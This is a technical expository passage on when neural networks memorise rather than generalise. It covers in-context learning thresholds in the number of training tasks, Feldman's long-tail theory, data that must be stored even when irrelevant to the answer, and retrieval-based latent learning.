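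They tested the same compressor on seven other datasets that they hadn't used to train it. Compared with CLIP's uncompressed representations, compression lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on all but one of the eight datasets. The exception was a set of biological tissue images, where accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. Perhaps a compressor based on captions and everyday photographs drops details that matter in tissue images.

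Dubois and colleagues warn that information discarded in compression can't be recovered if the tasks change. If a representation keeps only what a caption would mention, it may be impossible to mark which pixels belong to which object. They suggest keeping one original copy of the data and using the compressed form for the duplicates.

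## Memorising and generalising in transformers trained on many tasks

In experiments on in-context learning, researchers can choose exactly which tasks a network is trained on. They draw $D$ tasks from a wide distribution and train a transformer on sequences of examples, with each sequence generated by one of the $D$ tasks. They then test it on fresh sequences from the same $D$ tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the wide distribution. The sequences have no task label, so the network has to infer the task from the examples.

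The network can store the $D$ tasks and work out which one fits the sequence, or it can learn a method that works for any task in the wide distribution. In the first case, it memorises whole tasks rather than single examples. The training sequences are all different, so a network that has stored the tasks still predicts new sequences from those tasks well. It fails only when the tasks change, which is a distribution shift.

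### Two ideal predictors

In the simplest version, each task is an urn that holds $m$ kinds of ball in fixed proportions. The network sees balls drawn one after another, each returned to the urn before the next draw, and predicts the next one. Suppose the first $n$ balls include $n_k$ of kind $k$, and let $w_{d,k}$ be the share of kind $k$ in urn $d$. The memorising predictor assumes that the sequence comes from one of the $D$ training urns:

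$$p_{\text{mem}}(k) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d\, w_{d,k}, \qquad q_d = \frac{\prod_j w_{d,j}^{\,n_j}}{\sum_{e=1}^{D}\prod_j w_{e,j}^{\,n_j}}.$$

The weight $q_d$ is the probability of urn $d$ given the balls so far. The generalising predictor assumes instead that all proportions were equally likely beforehand. Bayes's rule then reduces to counting, with one imaginary ball of each kind added:

$$p_{\text{gen}}(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}.$$

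Suppose there are two training urns containing red and black balls, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. After red, red, black, the memorising predictor gives the first urn a weight of 0.8 and predicts red with a probability of 68%. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 60%. Now suppose the balls come from a new urn with 60% red balls. After 60 red and 40 black balls, the memorising predictor gives the 80% urn a weight of almost 1, so it predicts red with a probability of almost 80%, and drawing more balls moves the weight even closer to 1. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 59.8%. The table shows the average number of extra bits each predictor uses over 100 balls, compared with someone who knew the proportions.

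| Extra bits over 100 balls | Training urn, 80% red | New urn, 60% red |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising predictor | 1.0 | 16 |
| Generalising predictor | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, because its assumption about where the sequences come from is exactly right. A network that uses the generalising predictor therefore has a higher expected loss on those tasks than one that uses the memorising predictor.

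The generalising predictor's shortfall shrinks as $D$ grows. Naming one of $D$ urns takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so the memorising predictor needs at most that many extra bits per sequence on average. With eight kinds of ball and 128 balls per sequence, the generalising predictor needs about 13 extra bits. Memorising saves about 11 bits per sequence with 4 urns, 5 with 256 and 1 with 4,096. With many more urns, the two predictors make nearly the same predictions.

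The same pair of predictors exists for linear regression. Here a task is a list of numbers $w$, each example is an input $x$ with an answer $y = w \cdot x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $w$ comes from a normal distribution. Both predictors estimate $w$ from the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d\, w_d, \quad q_d \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_d\cdot x_j)^2\Big), \qquad \hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

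The rows of $X$ are the inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The memorising predictor averages the stored tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits a line while keeping its slope small. Suppose the only training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the first example is $x = 1$, $y = 0.4$. The memorising estimate of the slope is then 0.92, and the ridge estimate is 0.32. If the true slope is 0.4, further examples move the ridge estimate towards 0.4 and the memorising estimate towards 1.

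### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on this regression problem with eight numbers per task and up to 16 examples per sequence. They trained on squared error, which ranks predictions the same way as cross-entropy when the noise is normal with a fixed variance.

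With up to about $2^6 = 64$ tasks, the transformer did about as well as the memorising predictor, close to optimal on the training tasks and bad at new ones. With more tasks, it moved away from the memorising predictor and did much better than that predictor on new tasks. With a large but finite number of tasks, it came close to ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues located the change by keeping the number of tasks fixed and training on more sequences from each. Extra sequences brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and closer to ridge regression above it, even though they came from the same finite set of tasks. The standard run had 128 million sequences, so at the threshold the network had trained on several thousand sequences from each task.

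The threshold depends on the network and its training. For a smaller transformer it was about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks. More weight decay lowered it considerably, while more layers, wider embeddings or more numbers per task raised it. Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian, because it departs from the best predictor for the tasks in the training data.

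### Loss against complexity

Why would a network learn a method that is worse on its own training tasks? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer that the generalising predictor is simpler, and that the network gives up this simplicity only once enough evidence has accumulated. They tested this in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. Two were the urns and linear regression. (Their appendix divides the urn counts by the sequence length alone, which would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.)

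In the third, classification, a sequence lists noisy items with yes-or-no labels and ends with an unlabelled item. Another noisy version of that item appears earlier in the sequence. The memorising predictor compares the last item with the $D$ items it has stored, and the generalising predictor compares it with the earlier items in the sequence.

To see which predictor a network resembles, Wurgaft and colleagues compare their predictions. Let $d(\cdot,\cdot)$ be a distance between two sets of predictions, and call the network $h$ and the two predictors $M$ and $G$. The relative distance is

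$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

The relative distance is 0 if the network predicts exactly like the generalising predictor and 1 if it predicts exactly like the memorising one. A value of 0.5 could mean a mixture of the two or a network that resembles neither, so the paper also reports the absolute distances. After a short initial phase, a mixture of the two predictors described the networks well in all three settings. Training on more tasks moved the networks towards generalising. At intermediate numbers of tasks, longer training moved them from generalising to memorising.

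Their model of this behaviour treats the two predictors as rival hypotheses. Let $N$ be the number of training steps, $\Delta L(D)$ the average loss that memorising saves on the training tasks, and $K$ the complexity of each predictor. The log of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

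The network's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one. The first term in $\eta$ is the accumulated evidence, which grows more slowly than the number of steps because networks learn less from each additional step. The second is a prior that favours simple predictors. To estimate the Kolmogorov complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress each predictor's program, together with any stored tasks, with four file compressors and take the smallest result. The memorising predictor must include its table of tasks, so its complexity grows with $D$.

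Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the only adjustable parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, 72 maps in all. On average, the model explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for regression, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for urns, and agreed with 92% of them for classification. The weight on memorising also had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the relative distance, which they had not used in the fitting.

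The fit is impressive for three parameters, but the derivation of the formula is loose. To get the evidence term, Wurgaft and colleagues divide by the predictor's average loss. Doing this separately for each predictor would cancel the loss, and the evidence would favour neither. They instead use one constant $\gamma$ for both. The support for the formula therefore comes from the fit, which covers only sequences from the training tasks. The test combinations also lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so they don't show how well the formula extrapolates.

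### Why generalisation can appear first and then fade

Suppose that $\alpha$ is one half, that $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.02, and that the complexity term is 5. (All three values are invented.)

| Training steps | Evidence term | Complexity term | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 62,500 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% |

Early in training the network has seen little evidence, so the simpler predictor dominates and the network can solve new tasks. The evidence keeps growing while the complexity term stays the same, so the memorising predictor eventually dominates and the network loses that ability. Wurgaft and colleagues call this transient generalisation, which Singh and colleagues had described in 2023 for a classification task.

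With few tasks, the table is short and memorising saves many bits per sequence, so the network memorises soon after training starts. More tasks make the table longer and the saving smaller, and both changes delay the crossover. If the complexity term in the example doubles to 10, the crossover moves from 62,500 steps to 250,000. If the saving also halves, the crossover moves to a million steps.

The crossover time should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did in the urn experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues allowed 2 million training steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. But the last two crossovers they observed didn't fit the prediction well, because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

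The formula resembles a comparison of two-part codes, in which the memorising predictor uses more bits for the model and fewer for the data. But an actual two-part code would switch to memorising much sooner. Assuming 10 bits per number, 256 urns with eight kinds of ball take 17,920 bits to store, because only seven shares per urn are needed to work out the eighth. Memorising saves about 5 bits per sequence, so the savings exceed the storage after about 3,600 sequences. The networks trained on 64 sequences per step and would reach that number in fewer than 60 steps.

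On a long enough training run, the memorising predictor compresses the training data better than the generalising predictor, even with its table included, but it still fails on new tasks. The network also keeps the generalising predictor far longer than the bit count alone would justify. The formula's fitted exponents allow for this difference but don't explain it.

When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers between the attention steps, networks continued to memorise at higher numbers of tasks. They found that the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width, and take this as a possible sign that the penalty on complexity is weaker in larger models. But $\beta$ is fitted to the networks' behaviour, so it describes the effect of width without showing its cause. Wider networks can also store more tasks and may learn them faster, which could contribute to the effect.

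Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that there is a fixed threshold. Raventós and colleagues had found that above the threshold, longer training only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, however, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising.

Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer for 2 million steps. With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, it came closest to ridge regression at a step that grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$, and then moved away from it. With more tasks, it was still approaching ridge regression when training stopped, although the trend predicted that it would already have turned away. There could be a real threshold in the number of tasks, or the turning point could be delayed by increasingly large amounts as tasks are added. The difference may not matter to someone who has to stop training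 at some point. If the number of tasks is so large that the two predictors nearly coincide, the crossover given by the formula is arbitrarily late.

They also disagree about what counts as "Bayesian", though this is mostly a matter of definition. The generalising predictor is the wrong Bayesian answer for someone who knows the $D$ training tasks, but it can be the right one for a learner that starts with a strong preference for simple predictors and has seen limited data.

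### A race between circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain the threshold without appealing to a preference for simplicity. They studied a classification task like the one above but without noise. Each sequence had 100 labelled items and an unlabelled copy of one of them. The network was an attention layer followed by a perceptron, a plain stack of layers that can store labels. The network memorised the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs, and learned to find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label when there were far more.

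They propose that the two abilities belong to largely independent circuits whose scores for the answer are added together. Until copying appears, the attention layer doesn't affect how fast the perceptron memorises. The attention layer learns very slowly at first, because it spreads its attention over all 100 items and gets almost no signal from the right one. It also learns only from the loss that the perceptron hasn't yet removed. If the perceptron finishes memorising first, no loss is left to train the attention layer, and copying never appears. If copying develops first, it removes most of the loss, and memorising becomes very slow.

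The number of training pairs determines whether the network first memorises them or learns to copy, because more pairs take longer to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy trained perceptrons and found that the memorising time, in the units of their theory, grew as the number of pairs to the power 0.7. In the same theory, the time to learn copying is proportional to the number of items in a sequence. The threshold number of pairs should therefore grow as the sequence length to the power $1/0.7 = 1.43$. In the full network they measured an exponent of 1.41, which means that doubling the sequence length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the 0.7 came from separate experiments.

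Explanations based on limited capacity, a preference for simplicity and a race all predict that more tasks favour generalising. With plausible assumptions, they also all predict that larger networks memorise more. The following observations distinguish better between the three explanations.

Limited capacity can't explain why a network switches to generalising if it has room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy's perceptron could memorise 50,000 pairs, five times the number at the threshold. Transient generalisation is further evidence, since a network that ends up memorising had the capacity to do so all along. Even the larger transformer of Raventós and colleagues probably had enough room. Its dimensions imply about 1.6 million weights, and at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about 43 bits for each number in 16,384 tasks. But it also has to compare the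 examples with all of those tasks at once, and it may not be able to do that much computation.

If memorising and generalising solutions race during training, small differences in the random starting weights decide which one wins, so identical training data should lead some runs to generalise and others to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold and found this split, with few runs in between. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can't account for the split, because it gives every run with the same $N$ and $D$ the same mixture.

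Nguyen and Reddy theorise that chance imbalances in the labels start the attention layer's learning, because when a sequence happens to contain more "yes" labels, the missing label is slightly more likely to be "yes". In the most telling experiment, they removed these imbalances by training networks on sequences with exactly 50 labels of each kind. The threshold rose greatly, and many more runs failed to learn copying. The network's capacity and the length of the copying rule had not changed, so this is evidence that speed matters in its own right.

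The evidence on regularisation is less clear. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, copying fades only if weight decay weakens it after memorising has made it redundant. Wurgaft and colleagues obtained the same fading in the urn task by gradually lowering the learning rate instead. Differences between the tasks may explain this. When a network has memorised a label and can also copy it, both circuits give the same correct answer, so keeping both does no harm. In the urn task the two predictions differ, so any weight still on counting raises the training loss.

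The race and the preference for simplicity may also describe the same process at different levels. A table of more tasks is both longer to write down and slower to learn, so as $D$ grows, length and learning time can stand in for each other. But if speed decides the race, a solution with a short description wins only if it is also quick to learn. The clocks for addition were not quick to learn, and the network that grokked memorised its sample first.

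Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity decides whether other networks memorise or generalise, and it does seem to in a very simple one. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve exactly the training of a single linear attention layer on regression. When each task is defined by eight numbers, only 72 of the layer's weights matter. Each training sequence has its own task, so with fewer than 72 tasks the layer can normally fit every training answer exactly. Without weight decay, some combinations of its weights then keep their starting values, because they don't affect the layer's output on any training example.

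A network's design matters as well as its size. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two one-layer networks on tasks in which the answer is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. One passes each input through a fixed nonlinear transformation before the attention step, and the other applies a learned nonlinear function after it. The network with the learned function usually reaches a low error with fewer training sequences, but the other can do better on the training tasks if there are few of them and training is long enough. The theory relies on a method from physics that isn't rigorous, but its predictions closely match numerical experiments.

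### The range of tasks matters too

A network may learn less from a thousand similar tasks than from a hundred varied ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range of training tasks separately from their number. Each task was a linear regression defined by a vector of ten numbers. All the vectors had the same length, so each task was a point on a sphere. The researchers drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. A cap extending 90° from the pole covers half the sphere, and one extending 180° covers all of it. They drew the test tasks from the whole sphere.

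When each sequence had a newly drawn task, networks trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on those outside it. Networks trained on caps of about 120° or more did equally well everywhere. The threshold was about 135° when the answers were noisy, and also about 135° for a classification task. When the tasks were small nonlinear networks, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the parameters.

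In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains 94% of the sphere's surface, so these networks had seen most of the range. But coverage alone doesn't explain the threshold, which stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap contains only 75% of the surface. The angle threshold also didn't change when the network had two or three layers instead of ten. The threshold in the number of tasks, by contrast, rises with both dimension and depth.

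Goddard and colleagues varied both kinds of diversity by training 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks each, drawn from caps of different sizes. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap solved new tasks inside it but not outside. Networks solved tasks everywhere only when trained on many tasks from a large cap, though a larger cap partly made up for having fewer tasks.

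Given only a few examples, however, the networks that specialised on a small cap predicted tasks inside it better than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the direction. The ideal predictor for a cap gives directions outside it a probability of zero, so it cannot learn a task near the opposite pole however many examples it is given. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better on such tasks than this ideal predictor. They could solve them only because training had not fully reached the best solution for the tasks they had seen.

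## When memorisation is the better strategy

The memorising predictor was the best choice for the tasks in its training set and a poor choice for new ones. Storing examples can also beat a short rule in other situations, and discussions of memorisation often treat three of these as one. The data may include many rare kinds of input, with only one training example each. The learner may be tested on items it has already seen, or on exceptions to its rule. Or someone may later ask a question that nobody anticipated during training.

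### Rare kinds of input

Memorising can be necessary even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Feldman observes that most classes contain many subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, show different species from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but together the rare ones (the "long tail") make up a large share of the data. He assumes that the learner can't infer the label of a rare subpopulation from the others, so it needs at least one example from that subpopulation.

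Suppose half of all inputs come from 1,000 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 2,000. The other half are one-offs, which come from so many different kinds that none is likely to occur again. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, about 303 of the uncommon kinds appear exactly once, and so do about 500 one-offs. If the learner stores the labels of the 303 uncommon examples, it can correctly label another 15% of future inputs (303/2,000). Storing the labels of the one-offs gains nothing. But the learner can't tell the two groups apart when it has seen each input only once, so it has to store all 803 labels or give up the 15%.

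Feldman's theorem puts a price on each example of this sort that a learner fails to fit. Call an example a singleton if it is the only one of its kind in the sample. Then

$$\text{expected error} \ge \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons not fitted},$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind and $n$ is the sample size. A kind with frequency $\alpha$ occurs exactly once with a probability proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. So $\tau_1$ is the frequency we should expect of a kind, given that it has occurred once. In the example above it is about $0.19/n$.

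Feldman also calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting singletons under a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one left unfitted adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the singletons' labels gets nine in ten wrong, so its error is about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, higher than it needs to be. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, which comes from kinds that don't appear in the sample.

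The argument extends to labels that may be wrong. If the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label by a margin $\kappa$, the penalty for not fitting it is multiplied by $\kappa$. A learner that knows the rule for addition can recognise a misprint in an addition table, because the other entries determine the answer. It can't detect a misprint in a telephone directory this way, so it does best to store the number as printed.

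A stored example also has to affect predictions about similar inputs, because in most real problems the same photograph or sentence never appears again. Feldman calls this effect "coupling" and shows that his bound still holds if it is strong enough. Nearest-neighbour rules clearly have this property, and he argues that neural networks probably do too. The stored label then works as a rule for other inputs from the same subpopulation.

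All of this is consistent with the Occam bound. The learner can't find a short description of the labels of the rare kinds, so any accurate description it finds is long. But storing those labels doesn't shorten the total length of a two-part code, because they help only with later inputs of the same kind, which the code doesn't count. On long-tailed data, a learner that minimises the two-part code may therefore leave those labels out and fall below the best achievable accuracy.

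Differentially private training strictly limits how much any one example can influence the model, and Feldman cites its lower accuracy as evidence that memorisation helps. On two collections of digit images, one such method reached accuracies of 98% and 82.7%, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because private training methods also add noise, which may lower accuracy for other reasons.

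### Testing the long-tail argument on images

Feldman and Zhang test this more directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They removed the 32% of ImageNet examples with the highest memorisation scores and retrained the network. Test accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points. Removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6 points, so most of the loss came from having fewer training examples. The memorised examples contributed somewhat more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included mislabelled images and other outliers.

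The theory also makes a sharper prediction. If a memorised example represents a rare subpopulation, it should help mainly with a few test images of the same kind. To check this, Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of each training example on each test example, which is the leave-out score applied to someone else's label:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\text{test label } j \text{ predicted with example } i] - \Pr[\text{test label } j \text{ predicted without } i].$$

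They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in these pairs | Influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

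Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. MNIST has few such pairs because its digits vary little and each has thousands of examples.

On CIFAR-100, they then retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 influenced test images. Those 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so removing the training images did almost no harm on the rest of the test set.

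Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates, of which CIFAR-100 has many, or photographs from the same series. Storing a copy of a test image helps in a benchmark but is little evidence about rare subpopulations. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in different photographs.

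Feldman and Zhang warn that methods that limit memorisation, including model compression, will lower accuracy most on subpopulations with few examples. A smaller model can keep nearly the same average accuracy and still become much less accurate on a rare group.

### When irrelevant details have to be stored

So far the learner has stored only labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) describe tasks in which the learner must also store most of the input, including details irrelevant to the answer. They count the bits that the model reveals about its sample to an observer who already knows the source of the data. This count is a different quantity from the leave-out score, and it excludes everything the model has learned about the source itself.

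In one of the paper's tasks, each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the learner has to identify its cluster. A cluster fixes the values at a small set of positions, and the other positions are random. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters and 10,000 positions, of which each cluster fixes about 600 (these numbers are invented). The learner sees one member of each cluster. It can't tell which positions are fixed, so it stores the whole string and assigns a new input to the cluster whose stored string matches it best.

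A new member agrees with its own cluster's string at the 600 fixed positions and, by chance, at half of the other 9,400, which makes about 5,300 matches. It agrees with another cluster's string at about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The best match is the wrong cluster only about 0.5% of the time. If the learner keeps only half of the positions to save space, the gap shrinks from 6 standard deviations to 4.2, and at least one of the 999 other strings matches better about 17% of the time.

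Yet a far shorter model exists. A learner that knew the fixed positions could recognise each cluster by 20 of them, since only one random string in a million agrees with all 20. Writing down 20 positions and their values takes about 290 bits per cluster instead of 10,000. The learner can't find this model because it can't tell from one example which positions are fixed.

Brown and colleagues prove that in such tasks every learner with near-optimal accuracy has to retain a constant fraction of the bits in its sample. In their other task, the learner predicts the next symbol of a string. Each source has its own reference string, and the learner sees one copy of its beginning. If the strings have 1,000 bits and the copies break off at a random point, a copy has about 500 bits on average. To come within one percentage point of the best accuracy, the learner has to keep at least 430 of them, because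 the next test prompt may stop anywhere. If the copies contain errors, the learner has to keep those too.

Brown and colleagues also trained logistic regression and small neural networks on data from the cluster task, then used only the models' outputs to reconstruct the singletons, recovering over 97% of the bits on average. The bound doesn't imply that an efficient reconstruction method exists. They point out that unique examples from small groups, which a good learner most needs to store here, are also the most likely to be sensitive.

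The result depends on how many examples the learner has from each cluster. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) show in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that, in the task above, the irrelevant information a good learner must keep about a cluster falls by a factor of roughly four with each additional example. The examples disagree at the irrelevant positions, which reveals where those positions are. In another task, where clusters are clouds of points around different centres, the amount falls only in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples from the cluster. They also show that the learner in this second task can't reduce the amount in any other way without losing accuracy.

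Feldman and colleagues think language models face many such problems, because texts with similar meanings form clusters in a model's internal representations and many of these clusters are rare. That is plausible, but their proofs concern simple clusters of known shape, and Brown and colleagues assume that the clusters are independent. In real text, what a model learns about one subject often helps with another, so it could recognise from a single example that some details are irrelevant and wouldn't have to store them.

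### When the test returns to stored items

Suppose now that some of the test items are ones the learner has already seen. A table holds the correct answers to 10,000 items and guesses among 113 answers for any other. A short rule is right on 95% of items, seen or unseen. If a share $q$ of the queries concern seen items, the table is right with probability $q + (1-q)/113$. It beats the rule when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{r_{\text{new}} - 1/113}{1 - r_{\text{seen}}},$$

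where $r_{\text{seen}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the rule's accuracies on queries about seen and new items.

| Situation | Rule on seen items | Rule on new items | Table wins if the share of seen items exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works equally well everywhere | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The rule breaks down on new items | 95% | 10% | 65% |
| Half of the queries about seen items are exceptions | 50% | 95% | 65% |
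| Both | 50% | 10% | 15% |

A distribution shift can therefore favour either the memorised or the compressed solution. As with the code made for a 90/10 source, the result depends on whether the queries are the ones the solution was built for. A help desk that gets the same few hundred questions every week might do well with a table. If most of the questions are new, the table is nearly useless, and even a mediocre rule is better.

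A learner can keep the rule and store only the items the rule gets wrong, so it doesn't have to choose between a rule and a table. Of the 10,000 items, 500 are exceptions. Specifying which ones takes $\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{500}$, or about 2,860 bits, and their answers take 500 × 6.82 = 3,410 bits. That adds about 6,270 bits to the rule, compared with 68,200 bits for the whole table. The combination gets every seen item right, as the table does, and 95% of new ones, as the rule does. Even if the rule failed on nine-tenths of the 10,000 items, a 500-bit rule with its exceptions would take about 66,600 bits, slightly less than the table.

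Storing exceptions can also keep the rule simple. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that used the same structure for penguins as for other birds might get worse at the other birds. If it memorises penguins separately, the general structure can stay as it is.

Exceptions are worth storing only if they are real. Suppose the 500 exceptions are misprints and the test uses the correct answers. Then the rule alone is always right, and adding the list makes the learner wrong on one in twenty of the items it has seen. The learner faces the same difficulty as with singletons, except that it can compare the odd entries with a rule. Whether it should follow the rule or the entry depends on how common misprints are.

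Memorised answers may also be worth keeping for speed, even when a rule could produce all of them. The essay mentions children who memorise multiplication tables, perhaps because knowing the answers to small problems leaves them more attention for the larger one.

Language models may sometimes do better by recalling an answer than by working it out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, asked OLMo 2, a language model with 13 billion weights, to capitalise book titles. It got 87.5% right when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it worked step by step. They suggest that the model could retrieve well-known titles from memory, while writing out the steps gave it more chances to make a mistake. When they asked for an unusual format, with a capital at the start of the last word, accuracy fell to 47.8% for direct answers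 and rose to 53.1% for step-by-step answers. This pattern fits the table-and-rule comparison, although the experiment doesn't show directly that the model was recalling the titles.

### Questions that nobody expected

Training favours keeping information that helps with the training task, but a later question may need other information. For example, a learner that has kept only the sums of pairs of numbers can't answer a question about their differences, but one that has stored the pairs can.

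*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) studies a related failure in neural networks. The name comes from experiments with rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water in a maze without taking any. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it.

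Language models often fail to reverse a fact they learned in training. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can learn to answer "Who did Plato teach?" and still fail on "Who taught Aristotle?". If the original sentence is in its input, the model answers both questions easily.

Lampinen and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions by training transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks. Each codebook assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training texts gave a codebook's definition, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, a few symbols appeared in the definitions but never in an encoded message.

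The trained network could recite the definitions, and it could encode messages with the held-out symbols if the definition was in its input. But when it was given only the codebook's name and a message made of held-out symbols, its accuracy was close to zero. The same thing happened with 200 reversed relations held out of training, although the network had been trained on 19,800 other reversals.

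They then gave the network access to stored training texts. During training and testing, they placed at least one relevant text in the input, along with some irrelevant ones. The network did very well on both tests. Larger batches of training data had no such effect, and retrieving only irrelevant texts didn't help much, so the gain came from what the relevant text contained.

The network could recite the definition, so the definition was in its weights, but in a form the network could use only for the kind of task in which it had learned it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the compression in the weights is tied more closely to the training task and format than we would want. Their experiment therefore supports keeping examples where the network can read them again, rather than memorising more of them in the weights. In principle, a network could manage without a separate store by first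 reciting the definition and then using it.

Storage alone wasn't enough either, because the network also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training texts in which one part helps predict another, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12% on reversals and about 6% on codebooks.

Retrieval helped less on harder tasks. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to walk to 15 of the 20 objects in a maze, then tested them on the other five, which the agents had often passed. Agents with retrieval did better on these five than agents without it, but much worse than on the 15 they were trained on. On a set of facts about related categories, networks without retrieval did fairly well when the answer could be inferred from associations, for example that an eagle has wings because other birds do. When the researchers weakened these associations, retrieval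 had a clearer but still limited advantage.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the relevant text themselves. A real system has to find it among everything it has stored, which may be the hardest part when nobody knows the question in advance. The alternative is to write out likely reversals and other implications before training, which avoids the search but requires someone to guess which questions will come up.

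### How much to move into the general model

A learner with a separate store for examples doesn't have to memorise everything in its general model as well. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) ask when it should memorise something in both. They study the brain, where the hippocampus records experiences quickly and the neocortex learns from them slowly. Memories can move from the hippocampus to the neocortex, a process called consolidation. Experiments suggest that some never do, contrary to an older theory that all of them eventually move.

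The model has three parts. A "teacher" stands for the environment and produces examples by a fixed linear rule, with or without noise. A "notebook" stores 100 of these examples, each presented once. A "student", a linear network with 100 inputs, learns from the stored examples as the notebook replays them repeatedly.

| Teacher | Effect of continued replay on the student's memory of the examples | Effect on the student's predictions for new inputs |
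|---|---|---|
| No noise | Improves | Improve throughout |
| Signal four times as strong as the noise | Improves | Improve at first, then get worse |
| Signal one-twentieth as strong as the noise | Improves | Can get worse from the start |

The notebook recalled its examples accurately from the beginning but predicted new ones poorly with every teacher. When the teacher was noisy, the student eventually learned the noise in the examples along with the rule. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a memory once further replay would harm generalisation, which leaves the details in the notebook and only what is predictable in the student.

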